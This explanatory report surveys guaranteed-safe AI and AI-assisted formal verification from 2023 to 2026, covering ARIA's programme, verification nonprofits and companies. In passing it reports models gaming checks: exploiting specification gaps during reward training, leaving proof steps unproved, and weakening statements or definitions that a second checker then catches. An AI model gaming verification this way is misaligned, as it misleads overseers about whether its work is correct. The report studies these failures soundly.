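Machine learning was the largest area, and ARIA planned to entrust all of it to one new or existing nonprofit. A method for building AI that provably meets any specification could also be used to meet a harmful one, so ARIA wanted this research done in secret, with strong security and a board that had a duty to humanity. The June 2025 call excluded companies and universities from running the work directly, though either could set up a separate nonprofit. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

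ARIA placed unusually strong emphasis on governance. Applicants could write up to 10 pages on their technical plan and up to 40 on their organization. ARIA asked about the organization's legal form, how it would choose its board, and how it would stop a successor from taking its inventions. ARIA first offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them.

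These conditions were reasonable if the research was as dangerous as ARIA expected, but they made the job hard to fill. A leading AI company could easily supply the researchers and computing power but would have to give up control. A new nonprofit could accept the conditions but would have to compete with leading AI companies for researchers on a budget of £18 million for two years.

### From diagrams to drug shipments

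The theory projects were mostly mathematical. Many used category theory, which studies how structures fit together and lets researchers define precisely when two models may be joined. For example, David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK led a project on double categorical systems theory, a framework for assembling models of large systems from models of their parts.

CatColab, open-source web software from the related Topos Institute, is an example of such mathematics in use. A user chooses a type of diagram, such as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows marked plus or minus show what increases or reduces what. CatColab can then search the diagram for feedback loops, and can turn some other types of diagram into simulations. Its developers define each type of diagram with double categories, but users don't need to know this. CatColab makes it easier for several people to write a model and agree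 on it, which is the first step of the gatekeeper workflow, but finding a feedback loop is far from proving a limit on the risk.

ARIA looked for application problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many parts. It also wanted each problem to come in sizes ranging from almost trivial to beyond current methods. These criteria exclude the cases that critics of guaranteed safe AI had chosen, such as the human body, so success would do little to answer those critics. ARIA left out verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, though the programme later made cybersecurity its main application.

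The start-up HASH led the team on biopharmaceutical supply chains. During 2025 it held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. Medicine supply chains are hard to manage. A company can be forced to throw away an undamaged shipment because its temperature strayed slightly outside the permitted range, and different national rules often prevent it from sending a drug to another country that has run short. Some new treatments use a patient's own cells, so a lost batch cannot be replaced from stock.

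The interviews revealed a practical obstacle to building world models. Planners often keep their decision rules in their heads, negotiate them in meetings, and use spreadsheets to fill gaps between official systems. Much of what they know, including when a rule can be bent, is not written down. An AI assistant that reads only a company's documents would therefore miss part of what it has to model, and even an expert may not remember every exception in an interview.

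HASH and its partners, including researchers at Oxford, produced a library of supply-chain processes, mathematical models of them, and synthetic data for testing. They also described six possible uses, from predicting temperature problems to responding to disruptions. The synthetic data let the team work without companies' confidential records. However, it can't show how often a real store warms up, and the vaccine example shows how much depends on such figures.

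The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes two of the other eight applications projects, both led by Oxford researchers. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster's SAGEflex concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain is expected to connect to its grid. Small changes in when these devices use power could free as much energy as several large power plants produce, but it would be difficult to manage them all from a central computer. Morstyn and Foerster study a method in which each device learns to make its own decisions while cooperating with the rest. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

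In the second project, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker planned to use PRISM to check AI that manages business processes. PRISM is a program that calculates probabilities in models of chance events. The University of Birmingham worked with the drug company AstraZeneca on another project. The university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists that project as running from January 2025 to November 2027.

### Changing the race to build AI

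Dalrymple hoped the programme would influence AI policy as well as engineering. If scientists came to accept that AI with proved limits was feasible, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only in that form until the danger had passed. The first thesis supports this with a simple two-player game in which each player either takes the safe path or races ahead with mainstream AI.

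In the game, an accident is worth 0, and winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out to be safe is worth 1. Dalrymple assumed that racing leads to an accident half the time and the safe path 0.6 per cent of the time. A safe player has a 5 per cent chance of beating a racing one, and a player who loses to a racing rival keeps a tenth of the value if there is no accident. The safe path takes ten years, during which it earns about 17 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. The table gives a player's expected value for each combination of choices.

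| | Rival takes the safe path | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both race, for example, half the cases end in an accident. In the other half, a player has an even chance of receiving 1 or 0.1, an average of 0.55, so the overall expected value is about 0.28.

Each player does best by matching the choice it expects from the other, whether that is the safe path (0.66 versus 0.51 for not matching) or racing (0.28 versus 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. An agreement between the players would be stable once both trusted it, but a successful programme would not by itself create that trust.

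The result also depends heavily on the assumed risk of an accident. With a risk of 20 per cent and everything else unchanged, racing against a safe rival is worth 0.79, so each player does better to race whatever the other does. This holds for any risk below about 34 per cent. Dalrymple charted this sensitivity and chose 50 per cent as the least confident assumption, not as a measured figure. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would still have good reason to want a treaty, but would need a way to enforce it.

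ARIA's research could change only some of these numbers. Dalrymple guessed that people expected the safe path to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI, and that a successful programme would change these beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent. A working power-grid controller would be evidence that proofs can pay for themselves in one industry, but much weaker evidence about how long it takes to make superhuman AI safe.

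### What existed by November 2025

The calls of 2025 set out the main milestones, and all of them were still ahead.

| Planned date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine learning organization approves the platform's requirements |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four |
| September 2026 | The theory teams deliver a complete definition of the language |
| August–September 2027 | The platform teams finish, and the machine learning organization takes over their code |
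| End of 2027 | The applications teams deliver products or real pilot projects |

ARIA's further hope was that by 2028 some operator would be using safeguarded AI in its daily work.

By November 2025, the theory teams had completed their first phase, which ran until September, and the applications teams had spent most of a year on interviews, test problems and hand-written models. If the platform teams had started on time, they were a few months into their work. ARIA had also produced a much more detailed plan for guaranteed safe AI than anyone had published before. But there was no finished language, no gatekeeper, and no AI controller with a certificate running a real grid or supply chain, so Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration was still unmet.

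None of these milestones was due yet, but the timetable was a weakness. Each part depended on the one before it, so nobody could have tested the whole workflow until 2027, and the applications teams would have had about four months with the finished platform. A smaller gatekeeper for one simple system, built with existing tools such as PRISM and Lean, could have exposed problems much earlier, even if its language had worked for no other system.

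The plan also relied on the machine learning organization, which did not yet exist, to approve the platform's requirements, supply the AI and maintain the code afterwards. ARIA had promised applicants a decision by 17 November 2025, but it cancelled the competition because Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the same abilities soon (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

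## Nonprofits building AI-assisted verification tools, 2023–2026

ARIA had planned to give one nonprofit £18 million to build its AI. The nonprofits already using AI to make formal verification cheaper were much smaller. Two of them, Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF), have close ties to the guaranteed-safe AI coalition.

These nonprofits saw work that universities and companies had little reason to do, because universities reward new papers and companies need paying customers. Widely used free software, such as the code that encrypts messages, may have no customer willing to pay for a proof. A tool that helps people write specifications is also hard to sell while hardly anyone writes them.

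Kestrel Institute, a nonprofit that works on formal verification, has operated in California since 1981 and advertises itself as a "DARPA-Ready Formal Methods Partner". Newer nonprofits rely more on philanthropy, and on AI to do most of the proving. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that 10 to 100 people work full-time on guaranteed safe AI, including ARIA and university researchers.

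### Atlas Computing's toolchain

Atlas Computing began in October 2023 with two people, chief executive Evan Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham, and no office. According to *Announcing Atlas Computing*, the organization raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. It aimed to build prototypes and a community around Dalrymple's programme at ARIA. Miyazono had previously led research at Protocol Labs, where projects included the Open Agency Architecture, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*.

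Miyazono (2024) told supporters in *Atlas Computing updates* that Atlas spent its first months mostly on "fundraising, planning, writing". Atlas then worked with Shaowei Lin and the Topos Institute on a plan for an AI-assisted verification toolchain. In May 2024 there were only simple demonstrations of what language models could already do (Lin, 2024, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*). By September the three partners had a full report. Lin (2024) argued in *Safety by Shared Synthesis* that AI could spread formal verification through critical infrastructure "in years not decades".

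The four-stage toolchain gets a specification from people, documents or old code, checks that it matches what was intended, writes a program, and proves that the program meets the specification.

Drawing out a specification is difficult because people leave much unsaid. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another may want [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. Lahiri expresses the second reading as two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once there is in the result.

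Even this specification accepts the incorrect output 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither condition limits how often a number may appear. The checking stage is meant to catch such mistakes. Testing the specification on altered outputs would reveal this one, but only if somebody thought to repeat an item.

Another way to check a specification is to ask the user about examples. TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then shows the user an input with a possible output and asks whether it is right. One question about the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 would show which of the two readings above the user meant. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. But because TiCoder concentrates on disagreements, it may never ask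 the user about a mistake that all the candidate programs share.

Atlas received funding for these two stages from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, to build an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications. In *Atlas Computing updates* (March 2025), Miyazono reported a grant for a prototype that would start with descriptions of cryptography, and said Atlas had hired Jason Gross for the ten-month project. Cryptography is a sensible place to start because its standards are already more precise than most descriptions of software.

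Others have since built similar tools. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which turns a description in ordinary language into a formal specification. Lee and Heo's *Expecto* describes a tool of the same name from the Korean university KAIST, which does this by combining language models with older methods of program synthesis. *Verus-SpecGym* is a benchmark for such tools, with 581 specification-writing tasks based on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

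Lin preferred correct-by-construction code for the program and its proof. Software turns the specification into a program through steps that each preserve its meaning, so the result cannot violate the specification. Most AI systems now instead write a program and a proof as ordinary text, run the checker, and correct whatever it rejects.

By late 2026, anyone can write small programs and prove them correct with a general coding agent connected to Lean or Dafny. Tools for drawing out and checking specifications are still mostly research prototypes, tested mainly on short exercises.

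### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University, co-founded BAIF, according to Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*. In September 2025 the foundation published *A benchmark for vericoding* with MIT. Eight of its 13 authors, including Lin, worked at BAIF, and five worked at MIT.

The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The team collected them from earlier verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. They deleted any existing program and proof, leaving gaps for a model to fill. They also used language models to translate specifications from one language to another and to check the translations. After tests for errors and formatting, 10,868 tasks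 remained.

In one task, a program adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. In the Lean version, the lowest digit comes first, so the list 1, 1 stands for 1 + 2 = 3, and 0, 1 stands for 2. Given these two lists, the program should return a list that stands for 5, such as 1, 0, 1. For any two lists of zeros and ones, the specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to stand for the sum of the two numbers.

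A program could convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add them, and convert the answer back, which would meet the specification without doing the digit-by-digit addition that the exercise is about. In Dafny and Verus, the team partly prevented this by making some of the specification's functions "ghost" code, which exists only for the proof and which the running program cannot call.

A model succeeded if the proof checker accepted its work and a separate script found no known form of cheating, such as a Lean marker that leaves a step unproved. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on the hardest set, and received the error messages after each failure. The published rates of 82, 44 and 27 per cent count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and are higher than any single model's rates.

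| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The Lean figures cover only 2,361 tasks. The team reported another 4,006 separately because those tasks had weaker specifications that allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8 per cent of those.

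Dafny was easiest partly because an automatic solver does much of the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. To prove that the total is n(n + 1)/2, the programmer adds two hints: the counter i never exceeds n, and after i steps the total is i(i + 1)/2. The solver then confirms that adding i + 1 to i(i + 1)/2 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the second hint stays true at every step. In Lean, the model usually has to guide more of the proof itself. The benchmark team also suspected that the Lean code in models' training data was mainly mathematics rather than programs.

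The team read a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the original task required.

### What models achieved in 2026

These scores are now out of date. In May 2026 Leo Yao, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. Yao (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of them, while the nine models of 2025 had together solved about 31 per cent.

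The improvement came partly from letting the models work as agents, searching Mathlib and revising their proofs over many rounds. When Yao repeated the 2025 method with the models' extended reasoning switched off, the leading American models did about as well as their predecessors. They did much better as agents, and GPT-5.4 needed up to 50 calls per task to reach 95 per cent.

In June 2026, the agent *AxDafny* solved 725 of 782 older Dafny problems (92.7 per cent), in which the program already exists and the AI only has to supply the hints. On a harder set, where it also had to write the program, it verified 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks. Only six of these programs passed the ordinary tests, while 44 ran too slowly and two used too much memory. None failed for giving a wrong answer. The proofs were valid, but the specifications did not limit time or memory.

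### Proving the cryptography in Signal

In its main verification project, BAIF aims to prove that the cryptographic operations in curve25519-dalek give the mathematically correct result for every input. The messaging service Signal and the anonymity network Tor both use this Rust library.

The library calculates with remainders after division by the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so 2²⁵⁵ is equivalent to 19. Ordinary processors handle 64 bits at a time, so the code can store each number as five 51-bit pieces and carry from one piece to the next. Anything carried beyond the last piece is multiplied by 19 and added to the first. A mistake in a rare carry might affect one input in 2⁶⁴, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who understood the mistake could search for that input.

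The specification for addition is short by comparison. If the pieces of the two inputs represent a and b, the pieces of the output must represent a number with the same remainder as a + b when divided by p. Proofs about points on the elliptic curve can then use this result without repeating the analysis of the carries.

The Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) has two projects to verify the library. In one, it adds specifications to the Rust code and checks them with Verus. The checks run automatically whenever someone changes the code, so they catch changes that break a proof, though someone still has to make the repair. In the other, the proofs are written in Lean. Tegmark (2026) presented a public map of the library's functions that shows which ones call which and how far each has been verified. The map is useful because a proof about one function often assumes that the functions it calls are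 correct. For example, a finished proof that depends on multiplication would be conditional until multiplication was also proved.

On 20 April 2026, BAIF and the Lean FRO extended the work to Signal as a whole. They announced Signal Shot, the joint project with Signal, at a workshop in Paris (Bhargavan 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). The project is open to outside teams. The company Runtime Verification says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that BAIF's programme is funding the proof and that the company plans to take part.

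Even with correct arithmetic, the protocol needs a separate proof that it keeps messages secret. That proof will have to assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve, which nobody has proved. Code that gives the right result can also leak secrets through timing. The security company Cryspen addressed timing when it verified a separate part of Signal's newer code, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* lists three properties Cryspen proved about its implementation of the key exchange: the code never stops with an unexpected error, it gives the right result, and its behaviour does not depend on secret values in ways that could leak them.

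In May 2026, AI was not yet completing verification work on its own. Tan turned the curve25519-dalek project into a set of test problems called Dalek-Bench and found that an AI system built for Lean proofs did poorly on it. These problems depend on many definitions and partial results elsewhere in the project, whereas most tasks in the vericoding benchmark involve one short function.

### When general AI overtakes the special tools

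A small nonprofit can spend a year building an AI prover and then see a general model do better. Results from two students in Tegmark's group illustrate this risk. Tan built a system that breaks a proof into smaller goals, tries each one and repairs the failures. It raised the success rate on a trial set of vericoding tasks from 46 to 69 per cent without changing the underlying model. In the same month, Yao published a success rate of 95 per cent using a newer model in a much simpler loop, though on a different set of tasks. Yao also built a more elaborate search, which solved more moderately difficult problems at lower cost, but the simple loop did better on the hardest ones.

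By October the gap had also closed on some real projects. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, used 100 proof tasks from 11 software repositories, including compilers and cryptographic circuits. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 of the tasks without special tools for Lean. The specialised prover Aristotle had earlier solved 69. With the model Fable 5, Claude Code alone solved 96 tasks for $157, while Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds proof tools to Claude Code, solved 86 for $2,011. This last comparison is not quite fair, because Claude Code had up to eight attempts at each task and Numina-Lean-Agent had one long attempt.

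Lwin's own framework raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 93 to 100 and slightly reduced the cost, but its checking of proofs will probably be of more lasting value. After an agent finishes a proof, a second AI that has not seen the agent's reasoning looks for weakened statements, changed definitions and unsupported assumptions. Without the framework, Opus 5 at high effort solved all 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of its proofs relied solely on Lean's three standard axioms. With the framework, 96 did. Some of the shortfall arose because existing results in the repositories already depended on unproved steps.

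Better provers also make weak specifications more dangerous. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program, and the acceptance rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. Much of this rise occurred because the model exploited gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the tasks with such gaps and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. A nonprofit that helps people write specifications, or finds holes in them, is therefore less likely to become redundant than one that builds provers.

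Atlas Computing changed its plans before most of these results appeared. Around August 2025, it told supporters that it would now list neglected problems in AI safety and help specialists start work on them. Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent Research, the organization behind the Lean FRO, and moved much of the verification work there. Miyazono's stated reason was that the work suited a focused research organization better than a group of Atlas's size.

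General AI may be part of the reason Atlas Computing did not turn the four-stage plan into a finished product. Atlas's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* mentions experiments by Gross which suggested that existing AI was already good enough for meaningful progress on verified software. Atlas helped to start other efforts after that, as Gross left to start a company, Theorem, and Miyazono began designing a focused research organization.

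BAIF has moved from measuring models to using them. Its VeriLib toolkit helps people and AI agents divide up large verification projects, and BAIF also publishes instructions that general AI tools can follow to do verification work. Signal Shot becomes cheaper as models improve, while a prover trained by BAIF would become obsolete.

Other nonprofits also pay to have particular software formally verified. The largest published sum is the $20 million for the initiative described in the Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative*. The initiative covers software that produces a short cryptographic proof that a long computation was done correctly, so others need not repeat it. According to Runtime Verification, a bug in a single step can silently invalidate every proof such software produces. Few free software projects protect as much money as the Ethereum cryptocurrency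 network, so few can expect a similar budget.

The American research institute RAND chose a smaller target and is paying Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. to try to formally verify the code that WireGuard, the private-network software built into Linux, uses to set up a secure connection. Galois' *High Voltage* puts this code at about 1,200 lines and describes the project as a stress test that may fail. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, verifying this code would take roughly three to four person-years, depending on which published figures one uses.

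## Companies selling formal verification and verified reasoning, 2023–2026

Companies that sell proofs need paying customers, whereas donors fund the nonprofits' work verifying Signal and WireGuard. Harmonic, Axiom and Math, Inc. began by proving mathematical theorems. Sequent, Theorem, &Truth, Certora and Galois prove properties of customers' code. Amazon, Imandra and Pramaana Labs check whether an AI's answer follows from a set of written rules. All of them use a machine to check the logic, but a person or a program, often a language model, first has to translate a person's words into logic, and no proof covers that step.

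### Companies that began with mathematics

Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023. Its model, Aristotle, takes a problem in English, writes it as a statement in Lean and looks for a proof that Lean accepts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician can also skip the translation by writing the Lean statement and leaving only gaps in the proof for Aristotle to fill. Sharpe (2026) reported in *Aristotle's waitlist is gone* that Aristotle filled simple gaps faster than Sharpe could, though the proofs weren't very nice-looking.

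When an AI does translate, it can make mistakes that Lean does not detect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from Kimina, another company's translation tool. Researchers gave Kimina the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the right answer is 45. Kimina kept the 51 but declared x to be a natural number. 3ˣ can then only be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. Anything follows from a condition that can never be met, so the translated claim has a valid proof even though the original is false.

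Published Lean files are the best evidence these companies offer, because outsiders can recheck the proofs and read the theorem statements. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* says Aristotle was the first model to produce formally verified solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Math, Inc., whose founders include Christian Szegedy, a signatory of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", used its AI agent Gauss to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem in Lean. Peer-reviewed journals have accepted papers from Axiom together with formal proof certificates, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This is sensible, since referees can then concentrate on whether the theorem is interesting and correctly stated.

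Lean does not check whether a result is new. Harmonic says in *Aristotle Learns to Code* that Aristotle solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), Terence Tao has tracked 32 solutions to Erdős problems by various AI systems, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. The same article reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem their paper claimed.

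Mathematics alone may not support these companies for long. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which six checkers accepted. General coding agents had already overtaken Harmonic's Aristotle on Lwin's proof tasks from real software. When Nvidia invested in Harmonic in January, Harmonic argued that formally verified results still had a big market (Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026)). By October it was looking for that market in engineering. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Aristotle can verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, and that customers pay according to use.

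Researchers had recently used Aristotle to find critical bugs in PHP, the language behind many websites, and programmers around the world rushed to fix them. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said that Aristotle rewrote some of its reactor's control software in four hours, working from one research paper and a 254-word prompt. The PHP bugs are stronger evidence because PHP's maintainers can confirm them. The DIII-D example shows how fast Aristotle can write software, but whether that software is safe to run a reactor depends on what Aristotle proved about it.

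### Proofs about customers' code

Sequent, a London company, grew out of a bug in the compiler for Vyper, one of the two main languages for programs on the Ethereum network. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, reports that Charles Cooper, Sequent's chief executive and the lead developer of Vyper, accidentally introduced the bug in 2021. In July 2023 attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, who later found the July 2026 bug in Lean's kernel, offered to help prove the compiler correct. Kumar, now Sequent's chief technology officer, had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-created CakeML, a compiler proved correct down to the processor's instructions.

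Sequent's product, Alan, lets an engineer state a safety rule in plain language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". Its AI then looks for a proof that the code always obeys the rule. HOL4, an older proof assistant that uses no AI, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Even this short rule is hard to state exactly. Suppose a program checks that Alice has 10 coins, sends them, and only then sets her balance to zero. If the coins go to another program that Alice wrote, that program can start a second withdrawal before the balance changes, and the check passes again. A specification that treats each withdrawal as one indivisible step misses this attack. Vyper has a lock to prevent such repeated calls, but the compiler bug made it fail. A proof about Curve's source code would not have helped, because the compiler introduced the error.

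Curve is Sequent's first paying customer. Alan has proved a limit on how much any user can take from the depositors in one type of Curve's pools, whatever sequence of transactions the user tries. The limit need not be zero, so how well the proof protects depositors depends on how high the limit is. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) says Sequent will concentrate on such blockchain programs at first. They suit formal verification because they are short and public, and because a bug can cost millions within minutes. Certora, an older Israeli company, sells to the same market. Its customers write rules in a special language, and its tool turns the rules and the compiled program into formulas for automatic solvers.

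Theorem starts from tests that programmers have already written. Jason Gross, who built a specification tool at Atlas Computing, co-founded the company. In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic published the largest project of this kind, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project used 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests by fuzzing, which means feeding a program a huge number of random inputs to see whether it crashes.

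Each fuzz test contains most of a specification, since it names a function to call and describes how to pass an input to it. The team turned "try random inputs and look for a crash" into "for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally". They compiled the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a simple published design. Claude then wrote a proof about the compiled instructions, which the proof assistant Rocq checked. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not cover them all.

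Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Failed proofs also led Claude to hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and it prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, and it has a public vulnerability number.

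EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points to the libraries rather than everything the libraries can do. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and programs that do one thing at a time. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions differ from those the proofs cover, so the proofs do not directly apply to the programs those servers run. A function that returns the wrong answer without crashing would also pass.

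In one stronger result from the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the format's published standard. If the team translated the standard correctly, this proof rules out a mistake shared by the compressor and the decompressor, which the Lean FRO's theorem about its own version of zlib could not rule out.

The security firm Zellic has begun formally verifying x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library. AI models helped write the proof, guided by experts. Zellic believes it is the first published proof of its kind and has put the files in a public repository. One program is a small result compared with 123 libraries, but most customers have x86 processors.

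Working from compiled code also avoids a common weakness in AI-assisted verification, which is that a model's description of a program may not match the program. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but object to treating such a run as proof that the code is correct, because Claude wrote its own description of the code and could have left out an error or an interruption. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the data store Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it produced roughly the textbook method, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100 per cent for correct syntax but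 about 46 per cent for matching the real program.

&Truth is the best funded of the companies that started with code. It announced itself on 29 October 2026 with $70 million in seed funding, according to *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026). Its founders are Clark Barrett of Stanford, who worked on Reluplex and signed "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, and the financier Chris Hsu. They plan to build a shared library of mathematical models of programming languages, written in Lean, and a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into formal specifications.

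&Truth says that AI already speeds up formal verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another factor of 100. At 10,000 times the speed, the 25 person-years of work behind seL4 would take about five hours. The company gave no benchmark results for this claim. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* notes that it also had no public product or customer at the time. The best evidence for the company is therefore its team's track record.

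### Checking a chatbot against a refund policy

The third market is for verified answers rather than verified programs. A shop that uses a chatbot, for example, wants to know that the chatbot won't promise refunds the shop doesn't give. Amazon's cloud division sells Automated Reasoning checks for this purpose. Byron Cook, who leads its work on automated reasoning, discusses them in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

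Suppose the policy is "refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened". A customer asks on day 20 about an opened item, and the chatbot says yes. A language model first turns the policy into a rule about three quantities: R, whether the shop gives a refund; d, the number of days since the purchase; and O, whether the customer opened the item. The rule is

R is true if and only if d ≤ 30 and O is false

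The customer's question and the chatbot's answer become three facts: R is true, d = 20, and O is true. A solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then checks the facts against the rule. The rule requires O to be false if R is true, but R and O are both true, so no values satisfy the rule and the facts together. The solver reports a contradiction, and the shop can block the answer.

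The solver's verdict depends entirely on the facts it receives.

| What the chatbot told the customer | Facts passed to the solver | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, for an opened item | d = 20, O true, R true | Contradicts the policy |
| No, for an opened item | d = 20, O true, R false | Follows from the policy |
| Yes, before asking whether the item was opened | d = 20, R true | Possible, but does not follow |
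| Yes, for an item with only the seal broken | d = 20, O false, R true | Follows from the policy |

The last row may be a mistake. The customer broke the seal to look at the colour, and the language model classified the item as unopened. The shop may count breaking the seal as opening the item, but the solver cannot check this because its input does not mention the seal.

The model can also mistranslate the policy. "Refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened" could become "if d ≤ 30 and O is false, then R is true". This rule requires refunds in those cases but doesn't forbid them in others, so the solver would not flag a refund for an opened item, or one on day 300. The English sentence can reasonably be read with or without that prohibition. The model also has to decide whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery.

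People can review the rules once, before the shop uses them, and a good product should show them in a form the staff can understand. Nobody can review the facts in advance, because the model extracts them anew in every conversation. One remedy is to have several models translate the same text and treat any disagreement as a warning. This catches accidental slips, but not a phrase that all the models misread in the same way.

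Pramaana Labs applies the idea to tax, medical diagnosis, cybersecurity and financial compliance. Its product withholds answers it cannot prove from the rules of the field, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Tax is a promising case, because legislators have already written the rules and much of the input is numbers. Diagnosis is much less promising, because a product could prove that a diagnosis follows from a guideline and a list of symptoms even when the patient has a disease that the guideline doesn't cover. Imandra started with financial trading systems and now also offers its reasoning engine as a tool that language models can call. The Marabou team wrote its proof checker in Imandra's programming language.

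### What the advertised percentages measure

Amazon has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its checks. A solver does not get a rule like the one about refunds wrong 1 per cent of the time, so the errors must come mostly from the translation. "Up to" also means that some customers should expect lower accuracy.

Even if a claim of 99 per cent accuracy is true, the checker may catch no mistakes. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong, a checker that approves every answer is right about the other 990. A buyer needs to know what share of wrong answers the checker approves, how many good answers it blocks, and whether the test used policies as ambiguous as the buyer's own.

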